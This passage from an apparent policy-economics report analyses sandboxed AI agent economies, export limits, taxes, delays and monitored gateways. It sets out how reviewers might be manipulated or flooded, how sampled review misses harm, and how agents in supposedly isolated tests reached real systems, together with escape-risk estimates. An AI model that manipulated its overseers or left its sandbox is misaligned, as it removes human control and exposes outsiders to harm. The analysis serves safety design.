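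**Conversion into computing budgets.** *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that tokens might buy computing power or a "real-world action budget", presumably an allowance of actions outside the sandbox. If the computing power works only inside the sandbox, the agents can pay their own bills, but the export share is still zero and someone outside must still pay the supplier. For the firm, this is a subsidy. If tokens covered its whole computing bill, it would stop at about $1.6 million worth of computing, because each further dollar would still cost it 20 cents of profit elsewhere. If it could use the computing power outside, the tokens would be almost as good as money while chips were scarce.

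The next table gives the strictest version of each rule that would still let the firm in the model expand, ignoring the cost of review. It also lists the harm each rule seems best suited to limit.

| Opening | Limit if the exit is certain | Limit if the exit is 90% likely to stay open | Harm it could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed release | 25% of value rejected | 17% rejected | Dangerous code, designs or messages |
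| Capped conversion ($8m) | No expansion beyond $5m | No expansion beyond $5m | A crash spreading to outside savings |
| Taxed conversion | 25% tax | 17% tax | Sudden movements of money |
| Delay, lasting work | About 2 years | About 16 months | Faults that take time to appear |
| Delay, fast-ageing work | About 10 weeks | About 6 weeks | Faults that take time to appear |
| Computing for use inside | No expansion beyond $1.6m | No expansion beyond $1.4m | Money or work leaving at all |

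Several mild rules can together be too strict. If reviewers approve 95% of the value, the tax is 10% and the exit is 90% likely to stay open, a firm can expect to keep about 77% of the value (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is just enough to make expansion profitable. Adding a six-month delay lowers that to 72%, even for work whose value lasts, and makes expansion unprofitable.

### What else can get out

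The export share measures how much the work is worth to the deployer, not how dangerous it is. A stolen password takes up a few bytes and may have no price inside the market. Neither a cap on money nor a tax would stop it from getting out.

This is why it is hard to solve the leakage problem by choosing the right number. Tomašev and colleagues prefer monitored gates to full insulation, and these would check the traffic itself. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing the web, and people would check whatever went out before it affected real systems.

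The same approach could apply within the market. Agents that run code, for example, might have to reach agents that handle data through a slow, monitored gateway instead of calling them directly. Tomašev and colleagues would start with narrow, easily controlled uses and test several designs before building anything larger.

They also doubt that human checks will be enough. A very capable system might try to manipulate the reviewers or send them more than they could read. Checking only a sample would keep the queue short, but if reviewers look at one piece in ten, about nine in ten harmful pieces will get past them.

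Commercial success increases the risk. To justify the last dollar of a $100 million computing budget, a firm needs at least $120 million worth of exports, so a profitable sandbox has to release a lot of work. If each piece released has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm within a year is about 31% at 1,000 pieces a day and about 97% at 10,000.

In the model, investment jumps at the threshold, so traffic out of the agent economy would jump there too. A year without accidents at an export share of 0.7 would therefore be weak evidence that 0.8 was safe.

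Monitoring also covers only the channels an operator knows about. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems. An operator should therefore expect some leakage beyond what it deliberately lets out. A fully sealed economy can have unknown channels too, so this is not an argument for adding more exits.

One safeguard proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would particularly worry investors. The market would automatically restrict agents when their capabilities grow suddenly. Warning signs could include a sharp rise in success rates on test tasks, or a group of agents using an unusual share of the computing power. The market could then quarantine the agents and limit their resources. But a deployer also hopes for a sharp rise in success rates. If the market is most likely to block exports just when an agent becomes valuable, a firm's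 expected exports are lower than the average chance of a block would suggest.

### Pressure for a wider exit

An operator that opens the exit a little to attract investment would find it difficult to leave the rules alone afterward, because the more firms invest, the more they gain by lobbying for a larger export share. Raising that share from 0.75 to 0.80 is worth $80,000 to a firm that spends $1 million on computing and $8 million to one that spends $100 million.

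The firm would get all of this gain, while any harm from a wider exit would fall mostly on other people. Firms that were refused a wider exit could look for loopholes, such as selling outsiders access to their accounts for ordinary money. Something like this happened with Goerli's test coins, which acquired a price although they were supposed to be worthless.

The operator might not strongly resist letting more money out. If its income comes from a conversion tax, it earns more when more money leaves. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom among agents, in which careful agents lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. If operators compete, a similar race could develop among them, with firms moving their agents to whichever sandbox let them take out the most money.

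However, deployers would sometimes want stricter rules. A firm with $10 million in tokens inside could lose all of it if another firm's agent caused an accident and a regulator closed the exit, so it would have good reason to support checks on everyone's agents, including its own. Its support would probably be strongest just after an accident and weaken during a long period without one.

### When no investment may be the right result

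Low investment might be the right result for the most dangerous agents, even though this report has so far treated it as a failure. If an agent can be useful only through a channel that could also let it do enormous harm, an operator may reasonably keep the channel closed and accept that no firm will pay to run the agent.

Suppose firms in a sandbox spend $120 million a year to produce output worth $160 million, and all of it can leave. The yearly gain is $40 million. If an escape would do $100 billion of damage, opening the exit is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of an escape by less than 1 in 2,500. A few hundred successful tests couldn't show that the risk was so low.

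Tomašev and colleagues come closest to this view when they suggest sealed tests for agents in higher-risk sectors, although those agents would stay inside only until their release. A government could pay for such tests, which require far less money than a working economy, and let out only the findings.

A strict seal could lead to deaths if the agents might otherwise have found a new antibiotic. If safer agents could do the same work a little later, the harm from the seal is limited to the delay. Otherwise, the operator has to weigh a benefit it can roughly estimate against a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

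Firms that stay out of the sandbox can still build the agents. A company that found the exit too narrow could run the same agents on its own internet-connected servers and sell their work to anyone. A sealed sandbox that attracts no investment makes people safer only if some other rule stops companies from doing this. Without such a rule, a sandbox with a monitored exit might be safer overall than a perfectly sealed one that every firm avoids.

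Dangerous agents may also be hard to identify. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that general intelligence could first appear in a group of narrower agents, each member might pass its own safety test. An operator would then have to watch what the agents could do together, and be ready to revoke outside access from agents it had once approved as harmless. Firms would consider the possibility of losing that access before they invested.
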